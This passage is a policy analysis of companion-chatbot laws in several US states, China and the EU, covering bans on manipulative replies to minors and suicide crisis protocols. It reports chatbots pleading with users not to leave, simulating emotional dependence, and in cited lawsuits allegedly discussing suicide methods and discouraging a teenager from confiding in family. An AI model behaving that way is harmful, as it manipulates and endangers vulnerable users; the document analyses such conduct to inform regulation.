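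Conversations with companion chatbots suggest that dependence is hard to see in any one message. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure storytelling. Behaviour associated with overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. People who donate their chats may not be typical users, and signs of overreliance and harm can appear together without one causing the other.

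A hundred replies encouraging someone to rely on a chatbot instead of friends may be harmful, even if one supportive reply is not. Most US laws list kinds of output, and regulators who test single replies could miss the pattern.

The evidence on teenagers is more limited. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. Some posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. Others described users feeling guilt, obligation and grief despite knowing the companion was artificial. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so their results can't show how common these feelings are among teenagers.

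Users may feel guilty about leaving a companion even if the law bans guilt-inducing replies. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the character if he could no longer talk to it. It notes that companions have no natural endpoint and suggests designing endings that users can accept. For example, some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left instead of dying. None of the state provisions on manipulation requires companions to have such an ending.

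### Washington, Oregon and Colorado

Washington's law applies when the operator knows that a user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed to minors. The Washington State Legislature lists eight techniques:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
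- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- encouraging the minor to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them

The listed techniques are examples of a wider category, techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". It is unclear whether a listed technique always counts or only when it has this effect. The word "including" suggests that the legislature considered all eight to count, but an operator could argue that a remark unrelated to any emotional relationship falls outside the category.

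The Washington State Legislature softened an earlier draft's outright ban to a duty to take "reasonable measures", as it did for claims to be human.

The Nexus of Privacy wanted the ban to protect adults too, because many of them are also vulnerable. The goodbye experiments support that position, since all the participants were adults. Adults have a stronger claim than minors to choose a clingy fictional partner, but few people would say they chose to be made to feel guilty for ending a conversation. Washington could have extended the goodbye rule to everyone and kept the romance rule for minors only.

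Oregon's limits apply when an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. According to Mayer Brown, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent replies that simulate distress, loneliness or abandonment, or are otherwise meant to arouse guilt or sympathy, when the user wants to leave. The operator must also take such measures against rewards or affirmations meant to maximise use, including those given on a "variable schedule", which makes them unpredictable.

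Oregon also forbids statements to minors that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". The law treats these as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to a human, which is a little odd, because an obviously artificial character can write "I need you" without fooling anyone. A court would probably still treat such statements as forbidden, since the legislature named them.

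Under Colorado's law, operators who know a user is a minor must take technically feasible measures to prevent "statements that simulate emotional dependence," according to the Colorado General Assembly. They also may not give minors points or rewards to encourage engagement. Healthier Colorado (2026), a supporter of the law, counts streaks and badges among these rewards. The operator of a learning app might argue that a star for a correct answer rewards learning, but a badge for opening the app seven days in a row would be much harder to defend.

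"Emotional dependence" can mean that a chatbot pretends to need a child or that a child comes to need the chatbot. The word "simulate" suggests the first meaning, but the Colorado House Democrats describe the law as preventing chatbots from *creating* dependence through romantic or sexual conversations, false claims to be human, or role-play with a minor. Neither description clearly covers a chatbot that makes a child dependent simply by always being available and agreeable.

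### New York's twelve features

New York's law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines the product much more broadly, covering any generative AI system that people can address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Operators may offer the following features only to users who have passed an age check. The examples are interpretations of the law.

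| Restricted feature | Something it would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a real person or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions | "I get nervous before exams too" |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure | "You can trust me, I'm your friend" |
| Presenting outputs as its own opinions or emotional appeals | "I think he treated you badly" |
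| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the cleverest person I know" |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response | "Are you still sad?" during a maths exercise |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Asking about last week's break-up |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature | "Part of me is really awake" |
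| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general specifies in regulations | Nothing until the attorney general adds a feature |
| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Tips for hiding skipped meals |
| Encouraging secrecy about the chats, isolation, or avoidance of professionals and suitable adults | "Let's keep our chats between us" |
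| Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Ignoring a safety rule to keep a role-play going |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | A sexual role-play |

Some news reports made the list sound narrower than it is. *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (Gioino, 2026) describes a ban on flattery designed to keep children engaged, but New York's law restricts flattery whatever its purpose. Washington's law restricts praise only if it is excessive and designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and New York's has neither limit.

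The first feature could also affect a lot of harmless fiction. A history app that lets a pupil interview Cleopatra presents a character that is human and alive. So does a computer game with a talking innkeeper, if a generative model writes the dialogue. This New York law, unlike California's and Washington's, has no exemption for games. It exempts chatbots used for customer service, efficiency tools, research and technical assistance only if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts businesses' internal systems.

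A more serious problem is that the memory rule, read literally, bars a chatbot from using health information from an earlier session, even to keep the user safe. If a girl mentioned a peanut allergy on Monday and asked for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday, the chatbot could not use what she said about the allergy. The same applies if she mentioned suicide on Monday. S9051B leaves the state's 2025 companion law in force, and an operator could argue that the older law's crisis protocol allows the chatbot to remember such a warning, but an express exception for safety would have been better.

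New York also judges deception by its effect on "credulous and unthinking minors", among others. Under California's reasonable-person test, an operator could argue that an ordinary user would not be deceived, but New York's definition largely removes that argument for features that deceive minors about the chatbot's nature.

### California's default settings

SB 1119 limits chatbot outputs and also sets defaults for two features that companion apps use to keep a relationship going. Operators must turn off persistent memory and push notifications for children by default, according to Eichen and Leong. The California State Senate press release on the law says only a parent can change these defaults.

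A character that remembers a child's secrets seems to share a past with that child. Namvarpour and colleagues identify this sense of continuity as one source of attachment. Notifications let the app restart a conversation that the child had ended. Turning notifications off also prevents most "I miss you, come back" messages without anyone having to judge their tone.

California's memory rule is broader than New York's because it covers ordinary information as well as personal matters. It is also more flexible because a parent could restore the chatbot's memory for a child with an allergy or a learning disability, while New York's law has no parental override.

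Turning off a chatbot's memory doesn't necessarily delete anything. A California State Assembly bill analysis, written before final passage, defined persistent memory as the chatbot's *use* of earlier information, and separately defined an "ephemeral mode" in which operators would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours. A child whose chatbot no longer refers to yesterday's conversation may wrongly assume that the company has deleted it.

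### Four replies to a 15-year-old

The next table applies the four states' limits on manipulation to short replies that a chatbot might give a 15-year-old girl whose age the operator knows.

| Reply | New York | Washington | Oregon | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed you" | Restricted: it implies an emotion and a relationship | Probably restricted in a notification; unclear as a greeting | Possibly, as simulated dependence | Possibly, as simulated dependence |
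| "I'm proud of you" | Restricted on a literal reading: pride is an emotion | Probably allowed, unless it is part of excessive praise | Probably allowed, unless it is part of a system of affirmations | Probably allowed |
| "Stay a little longer" | Probably restricted, as an emotional appeal | Restricted if designed to discourage a break | Restricted if it plays on guilt or sympathy when she wants to leave | Restricted only if the character seems to need her |
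| "Don't tell your parents" | Restricted if it concerns the chats or stops her seeking help | Restricted | No express limit in these provisions | No express limit in these provisions |

California's SB 1119 would probably restrict the first two replies as well, because its limits on output include claims to feel emotion.

Washington's rule on simulated loneliness applies when a user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that says "I missed you" when the user comes back. That greeting may work in much the same way, by suggesting that the user's absence hurt someone. The general definition might cover the greeting if it prolongs an emotional relationship.

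"I'm proud of you" is the reply that a legislature should be most reluctant to forbid. If a girl tells a chatbot that she has spoken to a school counsellor, praise may encourage her to go back. A chatbot in New York could write "That took courage" instead, which recognises what she did without claiming to feel an emotion. If that is true, it is hard to see it as flattery, though the law doesn't define the term.

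A chatbot playing a lonely character and a tutoring chatbot with one exercise left could both tell a user to "stay a little longer." Washington's wording, "designed to discourage taking breaks", probably distinguishes the two, provided that a regulator can find out what the operator designed the reply to do. The operator's testing records and instructions to the model would be better evidence of this than the reply itself.

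A chatbot can have a good reason to say "Don't tell your parents". It might say so innocently while helping to plan a surprise party. More seriously, a girl whose father hits her may need advice to hide her plans from him and speak to a teacher. Washington's rule covers encouraging her to withhold information from "parents or other trusted adults", with no exception for abuse. The operator's best argument is that this advice doesn't prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot. New York's rule handles most of this better, because advice to speak to a teacher directs her to a suitable adult. But suggesting that she delete the conversation before her father sees it would still encourage secrecy about the chats.

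### Warmth and manipulation

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Reason Foundation similarly argued that the vague requirements in Washington's bill would make compliance "a guessing game".

The Business Council warned that New York's restriction on personal opinions would catch an AI tutor that wrote "I think you did a great job on that answer". This is a fair reading of the words, and the enacted law still has no exemption for educational tools. The group's claim that "How can I help you today?" would count as an emotion-based question is less convincing. It also objected to a ban on the words "I", "my" and "me", which was in an earlier version but not in the enacted law.

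Supporters mostly answer by describing the danger. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, argued that legislators had to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That is a reason to regulate, but operators can't use it to determine which replies are acceptable.

Common Sense Media helped to develop the bill, and its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) offers a better answer. It describes the bill as covering features that simulate companionship through personification, emotional engagement and the use of personal data. On this view, New York doesn't need to separate sincere warmth from manipulation, because a chatbot's affection for a child is always simulated. The state can restrict the simulation and still let chatbots be polite, clear and useful.

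This is a coherent position for a companion app, but it has a drawback for tutors and games, which can use a little personality without trying to become anyone's friend. The children in Kim and colleagues' study rated the chatbot with the cooler tone as less helpful than the other, though tone wasn't the only possible reason. The attorney general can make rules under the law and could use them to explain that ordinary encouragement isn't flattery. It would be harder for rules to allow the Cleopatra app, because the restriction on fictional characters is explicit.

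The drafters in Washington and Oregon answered the criticism differently by adding conditions such as "excessive", "designed to" and "in response to" a wish to leave. These conditions allow more ordinary warmth, but some of them require proof of the operator's purpose. The rule on goodbyes avoids most of that problem because a regulator can tell a chatbot goodbye several hundred times and count the replies that plead with the user to stay. The available experiments suggest that such replies do keep people talking, which is more direct evidence than any other restriction on emotional manipulation has.

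### China's rules on dependence

China has the main national law aimed at emotional dependence on AI. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures took effect on 15 July. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) translates the term in the official title as "anthropomorphic AI interaction services".

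Article 2 defines these services as those offered to the public in China that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuous emotional interaction (full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). A general assistant that only answers questions would probably fall outside this definition, but one that a user comes to confide in every night is harder to classify.

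The measures give providers several duties:

- They must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users control over their personal data, as Xinhua reported.
- They may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.
- They may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits (China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026)).
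- They must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities before launch, and again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

The law firm analysis *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) identifies inducement through human-like behaviour as the central concern of China's measures. The American laws start from the same concern but mostly regulate the chatbot's replies. China also requires providers to monitor the user's condition, which could reveal a pattern that no single reply would show.

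That approach requires the provider to analyse some of the most private conversations people have. The provider must also recognise dependence correctly, because a false alarm could interrupt someone who is simply enjoying a long conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found that openly available language models satisfactorily detected 12 of its 14 overreliance behaviours in at least one set-up. But the researchers are unsure how well this would generalise for behaviours that only a few users showed, and their transcripts were in English.

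Chinese scholars have criticised the measures too. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures need to define their concepts more clearly, specify more clearly which companies they regulate and identify vulnerable groups better. They would take a user's mental state into account. This makes sense for dependence, because a grieving 40-year-old may be at greater risk than a contented teenager, but it would require providers to learn even more about their users.

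The measures have applied for less than five months, so it is too early to judge whether they reduce dependence.

### What EU law covers

The EU AI Act has no list of forbidden replies. Its Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems for users of any age. Four conditions must all hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
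- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A character that pleads with a user to stay could meet the first three conditions but will usually fail the last, since ten more minutes of chatting isn't significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate, so the case would be stronger against an app whose pleading kept a teenager awake every night for months. Someone would still have to link the lost sleep to the pleading, which is difficult without the company's data.

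Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. This helps a 15-year-old more than a lonely adult, because loneliness isn't on the list, though it might sometimes result from a person's social situation. This ban also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

EU consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. European Commission guidance from 2021 counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A chatbot message that makes users feel guilty for leaving might therefore break consumer law even when it doesn't break the AI Act. But the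 Directive doesn't mention chatbots, so a consumer authority would have to argue that it covers such messages.

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could specifically ban companion apps from putting emotional pressure on users who want to leave. Such a rule would fit well with the topics of the Commission's 2025 consultation on the Act, which covered dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, all of which are relevant to companion apps. But the Act isn't yet law and still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

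## Crisis protocols for suicide and self-harm

The duty to respond to talk of suicide covers users of every age, whereas most limits on manipulation protect only minors. All twelve state companion laws require operators to have a crisis protocol, and most forbid them to offer the chatbot without one. The protocol must detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, such as 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline. The laws differ mainly in how good the detection must be and what the operator must do if the user keeps talking about suicide after the referral.

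### What the laws require at each step

A full protocol has five steps:

1. **Detect.** Software looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what the user writes.
2. **Respond.** The chatbot changes its own replies, for example by dropping a role-play and refusing to discuss methods.
3. **Refer.** The user sees how to reach a crisis service.
4. **Escalate.** If the danger seems serious or continues, the operator does more, such as having a person read the chat or alerting a parent.
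5. **Record.** The operator keeps or publishes information about what happened.

No state law covers all five steps in detail. The table compares the laws that word them most distinctively.

| Law | Detect | Respond and refer | Escalate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | "Reasonable efforts" | Refer to 988, a text line or another crisis service | Nothing specific | Nothing in the protocol section |
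| California, SB 243 | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer to a hotline or text line | Nothing specific | Publish the protocol; report yearly |
| Washington | "Reasonable methods" | Prevent content that encourages or describes self-harm; automated or human referral | Nothing specific | Publish the protocol and referral information |
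| Oregon | "Evidence-based methods" | Prevent encouragement; give 988's contact details and a link | Further intervention based on clinical best practices | Publish the protocol; report yearly |
| Colorado | A protocol for prompts about suicide or self-harm | Refer to a crisis service | Procedures for repeated or severe signs | Report yearly to the attorney general |
| California, SB 1119 (children) | Must identify a "credible and imminent threat" | Timely support in the app, with a clear referral | Alert a linked parent or offer a direct route to a crisis line | Keep certain conversations for at least three years |

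Tobey and colleagues report that Georgia also requires escalation and that several states require protocols to cover other dangers, such as violence towards others and eating disorders.

Under SB 243, an operator may not let its chatbots engage with users unless it maintains a crisis protocol, so an operator without one violates the law even if no user ever mentions suicide. New York's law works similarly, but the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) calls only for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. A single failure therefore isn't automatically a violation, as with Washington's rule on claims to be human.

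According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 243 applies only to platforms that offer several chatbots. If that were right, an app with a single character would have no crisis duty. The law's definition refers to "companion chatbots" in the plural, but courts commonly read a plural in a statute as including the singular, and the danger does not depend on how many characters an app has.

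California's SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for "measuring suicidal ideation", but it does so in the section on annual reports, not the one on protocols. Operators must report how often they referred users but not how many users had suicidal thoughts, so it is unclear what they are supposed to measure. The more useful reading is that the software that triggers referrals must be based on evidence. Tobey and colleagues overlook the phrase when they say that only Oregon's and Hawaii's laws refer even indirectly to clinical practice.

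The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) avoids the problem by applying the standard directly to detection. It also requires the operator to have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes further if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving the referral. An earlier draft, *A-Eng. SB 1546*, would have had the chatbot repeat the referral until the user stopped expressing such thoughts. The change was a clear improvement, because someone who has repeatedly ignored a referral probably needs a different response, and a user could have ended the repetition by hiding what they felt.

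Oregon lets the chatbot refer users it identifies as under 25 to an accredited "youthline" instead of 988. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* describes one such service, YouthLine, where trained teenagers answer calls, texts and chats from other teenagers. Lines for Life runs YouthLine and campaigned for the law, so it has relevant expertise and an interest in the referrals.

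### Alerts to parents

SB 1119's duties towards children begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy, an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child that it is doing so, unless notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child. Or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or another crisis line.

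The law therefore doesn't guarantee that a parent will hear about the danger in time. An operator could give every child the direct connection and send no alert before a child is harmed. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. According to a legislative analysis, an earlier version required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs that the child faced a substantial risk of various harms. The enacted rule is better for a child whose parent is the source of the danger, but weaker for one whose parents would have acted at once.

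The choice may also affect what evidence the operator must keep. An operator must keep any conversation indicating serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years if it has notified a parent or knows that the conversations resulted in a death or serious self-harm. The duty doesn't clearly apply if the operator offered only the direct connection and never learned what happened. A careful operator would keep the records either way, because a family or a court may later need them.

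SB 1119 bans persistent memory for children by default but exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so a chatbot may retain a warning. New York's S9051B has no such exemption.

### California's proposal for a pause

Assembly Bill (AB) 1988, introduced by Gail Pellerin in February 2026, would have gone further than any of these laws by stopping the conversation. Its first version required a 20-minute pause if a user repeated or escalated a credible statement about harming themselves or others. The April version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), replaced the fixed pause with human review:

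1. After the first credible statement, the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, gives 988's details and warns that a second statement will lead to a pause.
2. After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops conversing and shows a message encouraging the user to contact a person.
3. The pause continues until an employee or agent of the operator has read the statements in context, decided what to do and documented the reasons.

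The reviewer could have resumed the chat, suspended the account or notified contacts or authorities, depending on the operator's published policy. The operator could not have called the pause a punishment or given the user a diagnosis.

The bill's two Assembly policy committees approved it 14–0 and 16–0 (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1988*, 2026), and it reached the Senate on 21 May. In June, Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings cancelled, the last of which was listed as the final hearing. GovBuddy gives no reason for the cancellations. The bill appears to have gone no further before the two-year session ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new one. The California Legislature's April analysis named only one opponent, the California Broadband & Video Association, which objected that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad.

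The bill set no deadline for the human review. A large company could have staff available all night, but a user of a small app might write something alarming at 2 a.m. and get no reply until the office opened. The bill's findings cite research from crisis counselling, in which pauses reduce emotional intensity. But a counsellor stays with the person during a pause, while someone attached to a chatbot may feel abandoned when it stops replying. The pause would have been safer if the bill had required a person to take over within minutes.

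### How software detects a crisis

The simplest detector checks messages against a list of words and phrases. It finds "I want to kill myself" quickly and with little computing power, but it may also flag "this homework is killing me" and miss "everyone will be better off soon". AB 1988 would have required operators to consider context and not rely on keywords alone.

A classifier is a program trained on messages that people have labelled as worrying or harmless. It gives each new message a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers a response. Lowering this threshold catches more people in danger but produces more false alarms. A classifier that reads one message at a time can still misjudge "I've decided", because the meaning depends on what the user was deciding.

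Some systems use a language model to analyse a longer stretch of conversation. The model can connect "I've decided" with a message about suicide from an hour earlier, and it can identify a frightening sentence as part of a user's novel. This costs more to run, and the model can only use the text the operator gives it, which may not include messages from other sessions.

Operators can combine these methods. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by the California Legislature, says the company uses automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, to find content that breaks its rules, and that staff may review what the tools flag. However, the policy covers all kinds of violation, so it doesn't establish how well the company detects suicidal users.

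Long conversations are difficult partly because danger can build up without any single alarming message. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that current filters catch overt suicidal content but are relatively insensitive to early warning signs in how a conversation develops. They ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation involved no real people and didn't concern suicide, but it illustrates a change that a detector reading one message at a time would probably miss.

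A chatbot's safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many more messages. Dohnány and colleagues point out that safety tests often use short simulated chats, while some real conversations last for days.

Indirect language is also hard to detect. A Character.AI bot's final messages to Sewell Setzer reportedly included "come home to me as soon as possible", which on its own could be a line from any romance. Recognising the danger required knowing what "home" had come to mean in that relationship. Detectors may also work worst for some of the users who need them most, because people with psychosis or mania may write in ways that were rare in the training data.

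Detecting self-harm content achieves little unless it leads to action. The Raine family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content. If so, the failure came at a step after detection.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a chatbot with 1,000,000 users would have 1,500 such users each week. The estimate relies on the company's own detection methods, and a companion app's rate could be quite different.

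Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of the users who show these signs, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it ignores 99% of everyone else. Both figures are invented, and they describe a good detector.

| | Users who show explicit signs | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

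Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or about 12%, are correct, because wrongly flagging even 1% of a very large group produces many false alerts. As with age estimates, the share of correct alerts also depends on how common the signs are. If 1.5% of users showed them, as might happen on an app that attracts lonely people, about 58% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

At the original rate, raising the detector's specificity to 99.9% would also cut the false alerts to about 1,000, and more than half of all alerts would then be correct. But the 150 people the detector missed would still receive no response.

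Some of the 9,985 may also need help. A user who is desperate but shows no explicit sign of planning counts as a false alert, but might still welcome a referral. The calculation also can't be used to predict who will attempt suicide, since many people who express suicidal thoughts never attempt it.

What this means depends on what the operator does with an alert:

| Action | Cost of a false alert | How certain the operator should be |
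|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis line | A moment's irritation, or the feeling of being misunderstood | Not very: a low threshold is reasonable |
| Alert a parent | Lost privacy and trust, or danger at home | Much more certain, usually after a second check |
| Call the police | A frightening or even dangerous visit | Very certain, with human review and signs of immediate danger |

For a referral, it is tolerable that only 12% of alerts are correct. Showing almost 10,000 people a phone number they don't need does little harm compared with the benefit of reaching 1,350 who might need it. Operators should still limit false alerts, because users who repeatedly see the same message during harmless conversations will learn to ignore it.

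The same accuracy would be unacceptable for alerts to parents. If 100,000 of the users were children with the same rate of warning signs, and every account was linked to a parent's, an operator that acted on each alert would contact about 1,130 families, 1,000 of them mistakenly. Some parents would demand to read the conversations and might discover that their child was gay, or had been telling the chatbot about violence at home. SB 1119's higher threshold, a credible and imminent threat, therefore makes sense, as does its exception for alerts that would endanger the child.

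The law also requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. This is fair to the child, but it may lead some children to avoid mentioning suicide or self-harm, or to use another app. Parental alerts can therefore make it harder to detect risk, even when operators use them sparingly.

A second check reduces false alarms. Suppose another detector, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, examined only the 11,335 flagged users and made its mistakes independently of the first. About 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285. Real detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

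Human review can add judgment that software lacks, but at five minutes each, reviewing all 11,335 alerts would take about 945 hours a week, or the work of 24 full-time employees. ChatGPT has hundreds of times as many users. Human review is realistic only if software first selects the most serious cases. It also means strangers read some of the most private things a user has written.

The New York, California and Oregon laws don't require operators to call the police. Some cases suggest that operators may do too little. The California Legislature cites one in which a 26-year-old man in Florida allegedly told ChatGPT that his preparations for suicide were complete, and nobody alerted the authorities before he died. In a case involving danger to others, OpenAI banned an 18-year-old Canadian's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it didn't tell the police. Eight months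 later the user, who had also opened a second account, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

These cases support having trained staff who can contact emergency services, but not sending officers after every alert. The message that mattered is easy to identify after a death, but a reviewer sees it among thousands of others. The operator also may not know where the user is.

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

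*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster et al., 2025) compared 25 general and companion chatbots in conversations where researchers posed as teenagers facing emergencies involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, compared with 22% for companions. They referred the user to help in 73% of conversations, compared with 11% for companions.

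These percentages combine all three emergencies, so they aren't success rates for suicide alone. The gap is still large, but laws such as Oregon's cover companion apps, so it is a problem for those laws only if operators fail to comply. Personas may contribute to the gap, because a chatbot playing a girlfriend or a vampire is meant to stay in character. Differences in the companies' models and safety work could also explain it.

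General assistants can still be inconsistent. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinical experts rate how risky it would be to answer each one directly. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in between. Protocols matter most for these intermediate questions, because a question about statistics may come from a student or from someone considering suicide.

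That study tested isolated questions, while *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) used short conversations. The researchers wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each, one about a relationship and one about depression and social anxiety that led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists replied to the messages as if texting a real person and then evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which was which.

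| Average across both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for the person to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The therapists mostly tried to find out what was happening, while the chatbots mostly gave advice. Scholich and colleagues concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsuitable for mental health conversations, particularly in a crisis. However, the averages include the relationship scenario, and the user's next message was the same whatever the therapist or chatbot had asked. The chatbots also date from May 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models. The difference in approach is still worth testing for, because a chatbot can display the right phone number without learning whether the user is in immediate danger.

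OpenAI's own tests suggest that such behaviour can improve quickly. In October 2025 the company reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, but OpenAI chose the cases and defined the desired response. It also reported that the clinicians who rated responses in its mental health tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

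There is less evidence from actual users. Healthier Colorado (2026), which campaigned for Colorado's law, cites a nationally representative study of young Americans who had asked generative AI for mental health advice. More than 40% said it had never directed them to professional help or a crisis service. This figure doesn't measure how often crisis protocols fail, because some users, such as someone asking how to sleep before an exam, may not have needed either.

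### Whether a referral helps

A referral can help only if the user contacts the service and the service then helps. The evidence that services help is stronger than the evidence that users contact them. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US crisis lines at the start and end of their calls. Their suicidal feelings decreased during the call, and the 380 reached again in the following weeks felt less hopeless. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway, and all of them had already decided to call.

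People who see a crisis line's number in a chat window haven't yet decided to call it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested a way to encourage people to use crisis services in a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service. A classifier identified users whose posts suggested a crisis. Some received a standard referral, while others also went through a short automated exchange that asked what might stop them from using a crisis service and responded to their concerns. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used one.

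The trial relied on users' own accounts of what they did, and it didn't measure whether suicide attempts fell. But it is good evidence that the way a chatbot makes a referral matters. Either a bare notification or a careful conversation about calling satisfies SB 243. Oregon's requirement for further intervention gives more reason to offer the conversation, but only after the user has continued to express suicidal thoughts.

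Adam Raine's case shows that repeated referrals to help may achieve little. In its response to his family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His family alleges that it also discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. If both accounts are accurate, ChatGPT followed one step of a crisis protocol by referring him to help, but undermined the protocol with other replies in the same conversations.

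Critics of scripted referrals also worry that an abrupt message can end a conversation the user needed. If a hotline number replaces a warm character the first time a user speaks honestly about suicide, the user may conclude that it is safer not to mention the subject again. They may then close the app without calling anyone, or learn which words to avoid.

No published trial appears to measure how often this happens with companion chatbots. The Stanford users who credited a companion with halting their suicidal thoughts are some evidence that continuing to talk can help, although they judged the effect themselves. Continuing also carries an equally serious danger, because a chatbot that keeps talking all night may become less safe as the conversation grows longer, and it can't go to the user's home or check that they are all right.

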